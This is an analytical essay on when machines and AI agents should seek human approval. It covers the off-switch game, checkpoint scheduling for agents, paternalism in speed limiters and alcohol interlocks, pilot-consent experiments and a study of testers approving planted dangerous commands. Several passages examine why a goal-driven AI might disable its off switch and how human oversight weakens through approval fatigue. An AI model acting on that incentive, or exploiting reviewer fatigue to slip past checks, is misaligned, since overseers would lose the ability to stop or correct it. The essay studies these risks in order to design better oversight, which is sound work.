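Delay makes asking less valuable. Suppose the agent needs the disk space for a download, and waiting for an answer reduces the benefit of a wanted deletion from 10 minutes to 5. The range of probabilities at which asking is the best choice shrinks to between 0.20 and about 0.937 with the perfect approver, and disappears with the weak one. If waiting eliminates the benefit, as it would with emergency braking, asking is worse than doing nothing at any probability.

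### The off-switch game

Designers can use Horvitz's rule to decide when a machine should ask. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined whether a machine that works out its own best action would choose to wait for a person who might stop it. They were concerned that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

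The game has one robot and one person. The robot moves first. It can act at once without asking; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it can only estimate the action's value to her, U, which she knows.

If the person judges well, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then at least as good as acting at once, because her refusal turns every loss into 0, and at least as good as switching off, because she allows every action that would benefit her. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both. In the laptop example, if p is 0.95 and asking takes no time, deleting at once is worth 5 minutes and waiting is worth 9.5. The off-switch game is close to Horvitz's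 rule with a perfect approver and instant questions, and under those conditions asking is best unless the robot is certain.

The argument works only if the person's decision carries information about what she wants. If she pressed the off switch at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting and would do at least as well by following its own best guess.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To analyse such cases, they assume that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They prove that the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

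σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

In this formula, π is the probability that the person allows an action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her answers closely follow her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. Waiting is therefore a mistake when the robot is fairly sure and the person's answers are erratic, as in the toddler's case.

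The paper's model of human error probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because in it people err mostly when little is at stake. With a moderate amount of error, the user in the laptop example might refuse 27% of the deletions that would save her 10 minutes, but approve only about one in 8,000 of those that would lose her 90. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

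Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants is less useful to the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The researchers also note that in their game the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

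Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a penalty for communicating. A robot that has no doubt about the person's preferences then never defers to her, even if her judgement is perfect. The laptop example gives the same result, because when p is 1, deleting is worth 10 minutes and asking only 9. In 1,000 simulated runs, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences, with no measure of its uncertainty, never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid such estimates, and that people who value the off switch should not penalise the robot for communicating.

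*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead has the machine preserve people's ability to achieve many possible goals, without guessing which ones they have. Such a machine would sometimes ask for confirmation in case an order was a slip. It would have a further reason to ask before an irreversible action, because the person couldn't change her mind afterward. As the human error rate rises, the best number of confirmations can rise and then fall, because someone who often errs will also fail to confirm orders she meant. In one example, where the person errs 10% of the time, the machine asks her to confirm once.

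### Where to check a task with many steps

Horvitz's rule and the off-switch game deal with single decisions, but an agent filling a shopping basket takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled where in such a task the agent should stop for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents, and seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Most of them handled errors by looking at the result, going back through the steps to find the first error, telling the agent how to correct it, and waiting while it redid the work from there.

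The model calculates the expected time for every possible gap between one check and the next. The user always spends some time looking at the result, and the agent carries on if everything since the last check is correct. If something is wrong, the user inspects the steps one by one up to the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes the work. The model weights these times by the probability that the first error occurs at each step. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the shortest expected total time.

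If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without error only about 35% of the time. A single check at the end will usually find an error, and fixing it may mean redoing most of the task. Checking after every step catches each error immediately but makes the user review many correct steps. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule was to check nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of them right, and to check only at the end when it got 99% right.

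The model assumes that each output is clearly right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well, and that an uncorrected error affects later steps. These conditions don't always hold. In the early study, one agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was hard to say whether that was an error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 (81%) said they preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference.

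The time saved depended on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks made tasks about 29% faster when the error came early, about 2% faster when it came in the middle, and 4.5% slower when it came late. Participants spent more time on checks overall, but each check was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to consider.

The saving would probably be smaller with a real agent of the same accuracy. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error, but at the accuracy rates used in the model, only about two-thirds of tasks would contain one. When nothing goes wrong, extra checks only take time. The experiment showed that people preferred some intermediate checks to none, but it didn't test checking after every step, so people might prefer a more cautious schedule than the model's. Zhou and colleagues did compare their schedules in a simulation with many that placed checks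 at random, and theirs were slightly faster than the best of those.

In these checks, the user sees the steps only after the agent has carried them out, so she is approving whether it continues, not the steps themselves. That is enough if the agent puts the wrong item in a basket, because it can replace the item. But if it emails the wrong person in step 4, a check after step 5 comes too late, and redoing the step won't unsend the message. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

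### What the calculations leave out

In Horvitz's rule, p is the probability that the user wants the action, and the catch rate in the laptop example includes only her refusals of deletions she doesn't want. Neither accounts for harm to other people, such as a colleague who shares the laptop and owns the folder. A designer can subtract the colleague's loss from the value of deleting, but asking the user won't prevent that loss unless she knows about it and cares. The off-switch game also leaves out harm to other people, because its robot serves only the person who holds the switch.

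The calculations also treat the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as prompts multiply. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and commented 28% less, although some of the change may have been justified trust. If attention does decline, each prompt makes users more likely to miss later unwanted deletions, an effect the laptop example omits. Suppose one extra prompt lowers the catch rate on each of the next 20 prompts by one percentage point, and one in ten of those 20 deletions is unwanted. The expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 90 minutes, or 1.8 minutes, which is more than the minute spent answering the extra prompt.

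Asking a user to approve every action could be less safe than asking about only some. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of requests and then gets steadily worse, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. For a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan assumed the decline in attention and did not measure it in people, so the percentages are only illustrative.

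Finally, the laptop example assigns no value to deciding for oneself. If the user valued being asked as much as a minute of her time, that would make up for the time the question takes, and a perfect approver would be worth asking at every probability short of certainty.

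## Liberty and paternalism as reasons for and against asking first

The laptop user might object to an agent deleting her folder without asking, even if she wanted the folder gone, because the decision was hers to make. Her objection is about liberty, and saving her a minute doesn't answer it. But liberty doesn't always favour asking, since some people would rather have a machine that doesn't interrupt them. There may also be good reason for a machine to go against what its user wants, for her own sake or for somebody else's.

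### Whose good the machine serves

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person against her will, on the claim that she will be better off or protected from harm. *Technology paternalism* (Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to smart products. Whether an interference is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Suppose a heating controller overrides a resident's attempt to let her flat fall below 12 degrees. If the reason is that she would be miserable, the override is paternalistic. If the reason is that a burst pipe would flood the neighbours downstairs, it prevents harm to others. If the reason is that the manufacturer earns a commission on the electricity, it is neither, even if the message on her phone gives a different reason.

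Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, assume that paternalism is a property of the reasons given for a policy, not of the policy itself. A rule that protects the neighbours is no less justified because someone also defends it as good for the resident. Anyone who rejects paternalism should therefore disregard the resident's comfort and consider whether the neighbours' interests are enough to justify the rule.

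People's resentment of a rule is a poor guide to whether it is paternalistic. Rules requiring seat belts on airliners and hard hats on building sites mostly protect the wearer, yet they met little opposition. Drivers fought hard against speed limits and bans on drunk driving, which also protect other people.

### Technology paternalism and the last word

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) coined the title phrase for a danger they saw in ubiquitous computing, the practice of building small networked computers into everyday objects. They feared that people would lose control in surroundings designed to run themselves. One example is a car that beeps until the driver fastens her seat belt. Nova, in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, quotes their explanation that this differs from ordinary paternalism because the machine acts by itself and its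 coded rules may leave nobody able to overrule it. The car beeps even when the driver has unbuckled to reverse out of a narrow gateway, which a police officer might overlook.

The beep is a mild case, because the driver can put up with the noise. Brey (2006) describes a harsher device that American cars briefly had in the mid-1970s. If weight sensors detected someone in a seat, the engine would not start until that person fastened the belt. Brey calls this behaviour-steering technology, which makes users do something that another party wants but they may not want themselves.

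Spiekermann and Pallas say engineers, marketers and regulators are likely to write such rules. As a remedy, they propose a "right for the last word", under which people could generally overrule a machine's decision and any exception would need very careful thought.

A right to the last word is weaker than a right to approve. If the controller turns the heat down at five o'clock and the resident turns it up again at ten past, she has had the last word even though nobody asked her. Being able to override the controller may be all the liberty she needs for actions she can easily reverse, but an override doesn't help once an agent has sent an email or spent her savings. The right therefore requires approval, or a veto with proper notice, before an irreversible action, and only a working override for other actions.

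The original definition of technology paternalism is too broad. In *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) quote it as uncontrolled autonomous action by machines that their owners cannot overrule, which would include a garage door with a broken switch. Rochi and colleagues add that someone must claim the action is in the user's interest, and that the user must feel it limits her freedom. They also extend the term to machines that the user can overrule only by giving up some function. One man they interviewed felt disregarded when a device made a security backup without asking him. He could have switched the backups off, but his data would then have been less safe.

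His complaint is reasonable but minor, since an unwanted backup does him almost no harm and he can delete it. So an action can fit the definition of technology paternalism without being a serious wrong.

Kinder and colleagues raise a different difficulty, based on fieldwork in British road maintenance. Health and safety rules already governed the workers there, so a new device might only enforce existing paternalism. The workers could also use the language of safety, and sometimes the devices, for their own purposes. A right to the last word must therefore specify who has it. The definition mentions the owner, but a driver whose van contains a tracker doesn't own the van or the tracker, so the right does nothing for the driver if the employer has the last word.

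### How smart surroundings widen and narrow freedom

Brey's *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (2006) gives the fullest account of both sides. The electronics company Philips first proposed ambient intelligence in 1999, as a vision of homes and workplaces full of devices that recognise people and respond to their needs. Its supporters promise people more control, but Brey points out the paradox that people are supposed to gain this control by giving it away.

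Devices can increase users' liberty in three ways. A device may take less effort to use, like a stereo that starts at the snap of a finger. It may give people information that helps them act successfully. Or it may do what they want without their having to do anything, which frees them from tedious chores.

Brey also finds four ways users can lose control. A device may wrongly infer what its user wants. Even if it infers correctly, she may have to negotiate with it whenever she wants something else, and may feel pressured by a machine that supposedly knows her well. It may serve somebody else's interests, or it may collect information that others can use against her.

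In one of Brey's scenarios, a bathroom mirror tells a man that he looks tired and recommends eight days in Hawaii. The trip costs $900 if he approves it within ten minutes, and he only has to press "yes". The mirror asks first, so it meets the strict definition of approval. But a seller has chosen the option, the deadline and the flattering concern for his health. Asking first protects his freedom only if he can see who benefits and has time to refuse.

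Brey argues that better technology won't remove the problem, because users lose control whether a device understands them badly or well. If it understands a user badly, it will often act against her wishes. If it understands her very well, it may reason in ways it cannot explain, so when they disagree she must distrust either the device or herself.

The first half of this dilemma has weakened since 2006 because software has become much better at working out what people mean. The second half seems overstated. Patients often follow a doctor's advice without understanding all the reasons for it, but they remain free because they can refuse the treatment. Obscure reasoning is therefore a reason to require approval, since a device that users don't understand is a greater threat to their freedom if it acts before they answer. However, a user who can't assess a proposal may still approve a bad one.

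### Speed limiters

A speed limiter finds the legal limit using satellite positioning, cameras that read road signs, or both. An advisory version warns the driver and leaves the decision to her, as does the kind the European Union now requires in new cars. A limiting version restricts the engine's power so that she cannot exceed the limit. This reverses the usual question about approval, because the driver proposes an action and the machine blocks it.

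The moral case for compulsory speed limiters begins with harm to others. Drivers often speed, which imposes risks on pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists who never agreed to them. The state already punishes speeding for this reason. If that punishment is justified, the same reason justifies a device that prevents speeding, without appeal to the driver's own good.

The first of three main objections is that speed limiters create new dangers, for example if a driver halfway through overtaking cannot accelerate out of trouble. The usual reply is that drivers should accept some extra risk to reduce the risk they impose on others to an acceptable level. But failed overtaking also endangers whoever is coming the other way. A better reply is that drivers adapt by overtaking less often, as those with limiters did in simulator experiments.

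Another objection is that a driver who cannot speed has no chance to restrain herself. A philosopher of technology interviewed in Mare's *Resistance is futile* accepts that a car is safer if it won't start until the driver fastens her belt, but worries that people whose surroundings always steer them toward the right action stop thinking about the rules and whether to follow them. Defenders of speed limiters admit this loss but think it is small, since the driver still decides how closely to follow the car in front, when to overtake and how much attention to pay. They also argue, rightly, that it would be indecent to let pedestrians die so that drivers can practise self-control.

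The third objection is that limiters would lead to machines that enforce every rule. Defenders answer that accepting one device doesn't commit anyone to accepting the next, because each needs its own justification. That is true, but it doesn't address their combined effect. The philosopher in *Mare* counts at least ten such devices on the journey to work. Each might be justified on its own, while all of them together leave people with fewer decisions to make than anyone would have chosen.

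A later and stricter argument holds that drivers should not be able to override the limiter at all. According to this argument, the state should regulate the design of a product if four conditions hold:

- The regulation greatly reduces the harm that users do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm itself.
- The illegal use ought to be illegal.
- The regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
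- No other feasible method works better.

The principle deliberately excludes harm that people do to themselves, so it doesn't support a ban on cigarettes. Its supporters would exempt police cars, ambulances and fire engines from limiters. They compare limiters to barriers that keep cars out of pedestrian streets, which few drivers regard as an insult to their moral character. Trials suggest that fitting limiters to all vehicles would cut fatal accidents by 25 to 50%, and that limiting versions prevent three to ten times as many accidents as advisory ones.

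This is a good argument for not needing the driver's approval. A limiter that asked her permission each time would in effect be advisory, and she would be deciding about a risk to other people. The argument is weaker against allowing any override. A camera might misread a sign and hold a car to 30 on a road where everyone else is doing 110, or a driver might have a passenger who is bleeding to death. Such cases bear on the first and third conditions, and how often they occur is a factual question that the principle can't settle. An override that records each use might deal with them, though it would also let some drivers speed and hope that nobody checks the record.

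### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock prevents a car's engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol in the driver's breath. A Swedish government announced that all new cars registered in the country would have one by 2012, but its successor withdrew the commitment. An official commission had estimated that drink drivers caused about 108 deaths in Sweden in 2004, 22.5% of all road deaths. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist tentatively support the policy and defend it against two objections.

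#### The driver's responsibility

Critics of Swedish road-safety policy argue that making designers responsible for preventing accidents reduces drivers' responsibility. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist reply that giving one party more responsibility need not leave another with less. For example, burglars are just as guilty even though the police have a duty to fight crime. Designers can have a forward-looking responsibility to prevent accidents, while drivers keep their own duty to drive safely and can still deserve blame when they don't.

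An interlock might still make drivers feel less responsible. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist accept evidence that pilots have become inattentive when familiar safety devices protected them, but they argue that such devices take over part of the pilot's task for the whole journey. An interlock only tests the driver's breath before the car starts, so it gives the driver no reason to relax on the road. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist also think it far-fetched that people would treat passing a breath test as proof that they are rested and alert as well as sober.

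That reply works for interlocks but less well for speed limiters, which operate throughout the journey. A driver who relies on a speed limiter may stop checking the speedometer and treat the legal limit as the right speed even in fog.

The claim that the interlock leaves drivers "no choice but to take" their responsibility for not driving after drinking is also odd, because someone without a choice is probably not taking responsibility at all. Several studies found that convicted drivers tended to go back to drinking and driving once the interlock was removed, although a programme with regular medical check-ups weakened this tendency. The device had prevented the offence without changing the drivers, which matters if the aim is to make people more responsible, but much less if the aim is to keep drunk drivers off the road.

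#### The charge of paternalism

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist consider three reasons for compulsory alcohol interlocks. Protecting drunk drivers from themselves is clearly paternalistic, while protecting other road users is clearly not. Sparing the public the cost of treating drunk drivers is harder to classify. An individualist can say that society chose to provide free emergency care and has no right to save money on it by restricting people's liberty. Others can answer that citizens are entitled to create a humane society, in which case the costs do fall on everyone. The answer depends on whether one accepts a welfare state.

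Hard paternalism interferes with voluntary choices, while soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough. A policy that protects drunk drivers from themselves may be only soft paternalism, because drinking impairs the decision to drive as well as the driving. About half of the drivers killed after drinking are alcoholics, who may not have drunk voluntarily either. But some drunk drivers know what they are doing, and only a hard paternalist would count their deaths as a reason for the policy.

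Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist would count the deaths and injuries of drunk drivers themselves in the case for alcohol interlocks. They consider an absolute ban on paternalism unreasonable, and argue that officials already ignore it in practice. The Swedish commission, for example, said that interlocks were "mainly" for protecting others, yet it included drunk drivers' deaths and injuries in its estimate of the costs.

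Whether to count the deaths of drunk drivers themselves can decide whether the policy is worthwhile. The commission estimated that interlocks in all Swedish cars would cost about 14 billion kronor a year, and that accidents caused by drink drivers cost 7 billion, made up of 1.5 billion in material losses and 5.5 billion in human suffering. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist concede that at those prices the policy isn't worthwhile even if every death counts, though they expect the devices to become cheaper. If the annual cost fell to 5 billion, and 3 billion of the 7 billion was harm to the drunk drivers themselves, the policy would be worthwhile only if that harm counted.

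#### Net liberty

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist also argue that interlocks might leave people freer overall, because the alternative is police, fines and prison, which also restrict liberty. Being stopped by the police for a random breath test is more intrusive than giving the same sample to one's own car. Prison takes away far more freedom than an interlock does, and the freedom to drive drunk is not worth much. Random tests interfere less than interlocks only if they are rare, but rare tests catch few drunk drivers.

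This is their most original argument, but it needs two qualifications. First, interlocks increase liberty only if the state also reduces its policing and punishment; otherwise liberty falls. Second, the burdens and benefits fall on different people. A sober driver who starts her car twice a day and waits a minute each time would lose about 12 hours a year, mainly to benefit people who would otherwise have been hit or imprisoned. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist answer that careful drivers already help pay for crash barriers and wait at red lights they could safely ignore. That is a fair answer for a wait of a few seconds, but less so for a minute.

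They also suggest an override for emergencies. The car would record and report each use, so anyone who misused the override would risk prosecution. The driver could still decide to drive but might have to justify the decision afterwards. This seems better than an absolute lock, although some people would find the resulting record of their movements and drinking more intrusive than the lock itself.

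### When being asked is the burden

Interlocks and limiters restrict people by blocking what they want to do. A machine can also restrict people by interrupting them. In *Technology Paternalism*, a speech for a German campaign that gives out mock awards for surveillance, Tangens complains about an electric kettle that beeps when its owner switches it on, changes the temperature, lifts it or puts it back. The beeps don't stop her from making tea, but they disturb her while she does it.

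Brey reports a more general version of this argument by David Tennenhouse, then head of research at the chipmaker Intel. Someone surrounded by hundreds of computers cannot instruct each of them. If they had to wait for her, she would spend her time passing on information they could have obtained themselves, and have less left for the decisions she cares about. Tennenhouse assumes that the computers will understand her needs, which Brey doubts. But the argument can still hold if they sometimes guess wrong, since she may reasonably prefer a few mistakes to constant questions when the mistakes are easy to correct.

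Freedom to make decisions includes freedom to choose which decisions to make. On the account of autonomy Brey uses, an autonomous person forms her own goals and values and acts on her own decisions. A woman who hands her tax return to an accountant still governs her own affairs, and it would be strange to say the accountant would respect her more by ringing about every receipt. Similarly, the resident who tells her controller in October to lower the heating whenever power is expensive has made a decision about how she wants to live. A designer who made the controller ask every evening anyway would be overruling her, supposedly for her own good, so compulsory prompts can be paternalistic too.

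The resident's standing permission deserves this respect only if she had a choice. Brey cites a warning by the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich that asking for consent comes close to blackmail if the only alternative to agreeing is to go without the service. If the resident ticked a box to get the heating to work, her agreement is weak evidence of how she wants to live. Brey adds that people often understand very little of what they authorise.

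Spiekermann points out in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing* that one drawback of letting users specify in advance what a system may do is the time they must spend setting it up. She also passes on advice from designers of software agents that an agent should take over decisions only gradually and that users should be able to pause it at any time. The controller could ask for approval during its first 20 expensive evenings and then offer to stop asking, since by then the resident would have seen what she was agreeing to.

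A user's permission covers only what is hers to decide. She can accept a cold living room for herself but not for her lodger. If he has a say over the temperature, the heating controller also needs either his permission or a limit that protects him.

### Binding a later self

People sometimes give an instruction because they expect to regret it later. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Volvo's plan to offer an alcohol interlock as an optional extra, which Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist mention, would let drivers do something similar. The interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, would be an imposition if the state required it, but a driver who buys one has chosen the restriction himself.

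The car should probably refuse even if he badly wants to drive home that night. He made the earlier decision while sober and for exactly this situation, and drink has now impaired his judgement. Refusing respects his autonomy because it follows the decision he made when he was better able to decide.

Earlier decisions shouldn't always override later ones. Suppose the resident locks her thermostat at 18 degrees in October to save money, and in January wants 21. She is sober both times, but her January decision is better informed because she now knows how it feels to sit in that room, which she could only guess at in October. If she couldn't undo the lock, her October self would be treating her January self much as a strict parent treats a child.

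A user's earlier instruction should therefore outweigh a later one only when there is a particular reason to distrust the later one, such as drink, panic or craving. A craving is often hard to tell from a change of mind, and a machine may be no better at telling them apart than a friend. A delay can help. If the thermostat unlocked an hour after the resident asked, a passing impulse would often have faded, and a resident who still wanted to change the temperature could do so. A gambler might want a delay of weeks before a betting site reopened his account. The right delay depends on how long the temptation lasts and how much harm the wait could do, and any restriction that could trap someone in an emergency needs a faster override.

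It also matters who benefits from the binding. A customer who signs a two-year contract she can't leave has bound her later self too, but the company that wrote the contract profits when she regrets it, so it is hard to call the arrangement self-control.

### When advance permission runs out

A standing permission can remain in force after the situation for which the user gave it has changed. As worded, the resident's October instruction still covers the January evening when her grandmother is ill, but she would not have agreed to that if she had pictured such an evening.

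A sensible test of whether the permission still holds is whether a change in circumstances affects the resident's reasons for agreeing. If any change voided the permission, it would be useless, since circumstances always change a little. When she agreed, she accepted that January might be colder than usual, but she didn't account for an ill guest. The controller applies the permission every evening but has no information about the guest, while the resident knows about the guest but may not have the permission in mind. The designer can reduce this problem by having the controller show which permissions are active and by making them expire. Monthly renewal from October to February would mean about five questions, compared with 100 if the controller asked about every proposal.

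The software may change too. *Regulation through “bricking”* argues that companies selling internet-connected goods have an unfair power to impose their own policies on those goods after purchase, automatically and remotely, under software licensing agreements. Suppose a December update lets the manufacturer sell reductions in the resident's heating to the power company, so the controller now lowers the heating when the grid is short of power as well as when power is expensive. The temperature still never drops by more than three degrees, but she agreed to the drops to save money, and some of them now make money for the manufacturer.

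A correction to the software that leaves its limits, purpose and beneficiaries unchanged needs no fresh approval. If an update changes any of these, the old permission should lapse until the user has heard about the change and agreed to it. This test is harder to apply to an AI agent. A user may have allowed an agent to edit any file in a folder before an update replaces the model behind it. The agent's permissions are the same, but its judgement about which files to edit may be quite different, and the user agreed partly because she had come to trust that judgement. If the agent went back to asking for a while, she could find out whether that trust still makes sense.

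Instead of asking before each change, companies can ask on the day of purchase for permission to change anything later. Courts may give that permission considerable effect. According to Crootof (2019), a contract notice that the company may interfere with a device remotely can prevent the owner from suing for harm the interference causes. The permission carries little moral weight, because a person can't meaningfully agree to an action that neither she nor the company has yet thought of.

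The right to the last word needs strengthening for the same reason. Garden Patch's *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism*, a summary of an article by Martina Kolpondinos, lists four powers users should have over a system: to override it, contest its decisions, inspect it and leave it. For standing permission, inspection is the most important of these, because users won't override a rule they have forgotten or never saw.

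### Risk to the user, risk to others and mere convenience

The argument from liberty for asking first is strongest when only the user is at risk. A machine may warn her, explain the danger and ask whether she is sure, but a competent adult who still refuses should normally get her way. The main exceptions are people who can't make the decision at the time, such as drunk drivers and unconscious patients. A defibrillator that shocks an unconscious patient without approval doesn't override any present wish. An earlier refusal would count, though, for the same reason that earlier permission does. Those who think paternalism is sometimes acceptable, as Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist do, would allow further exceptions when the benefit is large and the lost freedom trivial. Their example meets that description, but interfering with most of what people want to do with their own homes and bodies would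 not.

A user's approval is a much weaker justification when other people are at risk. A driver's consent to her own speeding doesn't make a pedestrian any safer. The arguments for limiters and interlocks justify a machine in refusing its user if the harm is serious, the device is accurate and the freedom lost is minor. Because these are arguments for preventing the user from endangering others, they don't support a machine that takes new risks with other people's safety on its user's approval alone. That would require the consent of the people affected or a law made on their behalf.

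When only convenience is at stake, a machine isn't justified in overruling the user or interrupting her all day, so her own preference about being asked should decide. If she hasn't expressed one, the machine can reasonably take small actions that she can quickly undo. That default shouldn't extend to spending money. Brey describes an idea from the consultancy Accenture for a Barbie doll that orders clothes for itself from the manufacturer with a child's pocket money, possibly without the child knowing. Such a doll should need approval for every purchase, probably from a parent.

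## Controlled experiments on people who must approve a machine's actions

A machine that asks before acting protects people only if its user refuses the bad proposals. In everyday use it is hard to tell how often users do this, because nobody has marked which proposals were bad. An experimenter can plant a bad proposal and see whether anyone stops it, or randomly assign people to a machine that waits for approval or one that doesn't. But little is at stake when the aircraft is simulated or the patient is a manikin, and participants know that someone is watching them. Experiments are therefore better at showing why approvers miss bad proposals than at estimating how often they would miss them at work.

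### Pilots who accepted faulty clearances

Air traffic controllers guide an airliner's descent with clearances, which are instructions about altitude, speed and route. Controllers have traditionally given these by radio, but a data link lets them send text instructions that the aircraft's computers can load directly. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots would give informed consent to such clearances. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict that the pilots should have noticed and stopped.

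*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, either because it breaks another restriction on the flight or because it is impossible, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

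The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes one such case from a 1999 simulator study, evidently the same experiment. A crew has programmed the altitude limits for its descent when the controller moves it to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits, because a change of runway often means landing from the opposite direction. In this case the landing direction stays the same, and the controller still expects the crew to keep to the limits.

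Pilots often failed to notice the deletion. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft now check for the specific changes they expect instead of scanning all their instruments. This habit can help them notice when the system fails to do something they expect, but not when it does something extra, because they have no reason to look for it.

Pilots whose equipment automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, pilots reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Olson attributes this to their knowing less about the aircraft's current state, including its altitude. Entering an altitude by hand is a chore, but it probably makes a pilot compare it with her current altitude. Removing that step simplified the decision but left pilots with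 less of the knowledge they needed to make it.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation misbehaving, perhaps because they had forgotten their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to replace it. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation were each associated with poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The result for low trust in automation is odd, because a distrustful pilot might be expected to look harder. Possibly such pilots use the automation less and so know less about what it will do.

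Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, while almost no descents on real flights would. A pilot who caught one in the simulator may have become suspicious of the next clearance, so the results could overstate how well pilots catch conflicts in ordinary service. All the pilots flew under management by consent, so the experiment shows that consent often fails but not whether a veto would have failed more often.

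### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The people in Anthropic's 2026 study had an easier job than the pilots, who had to work out what a flight computer was about to do, because the prompt showed them the dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

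Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through.

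| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for commands that auto mode allowed shows how often testers caught what the software missed. They refused only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Most of the commands they refused were ones auto mode also stopped, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. These results may underestimate how much a person would catch if she saw only what an automated check had passed on to her, since she would have far fewer prompts to read.

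Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, part of the fall could reflect differences between testers. Fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate was so low, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

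With over a thousand testers, the margin of error is small: the 95% confidence interval around 13.6% is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%. It is much less clear that the test resembles real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers on their own projects. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that figure doesn't show whether they are more or less careful than the testers, because most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions.

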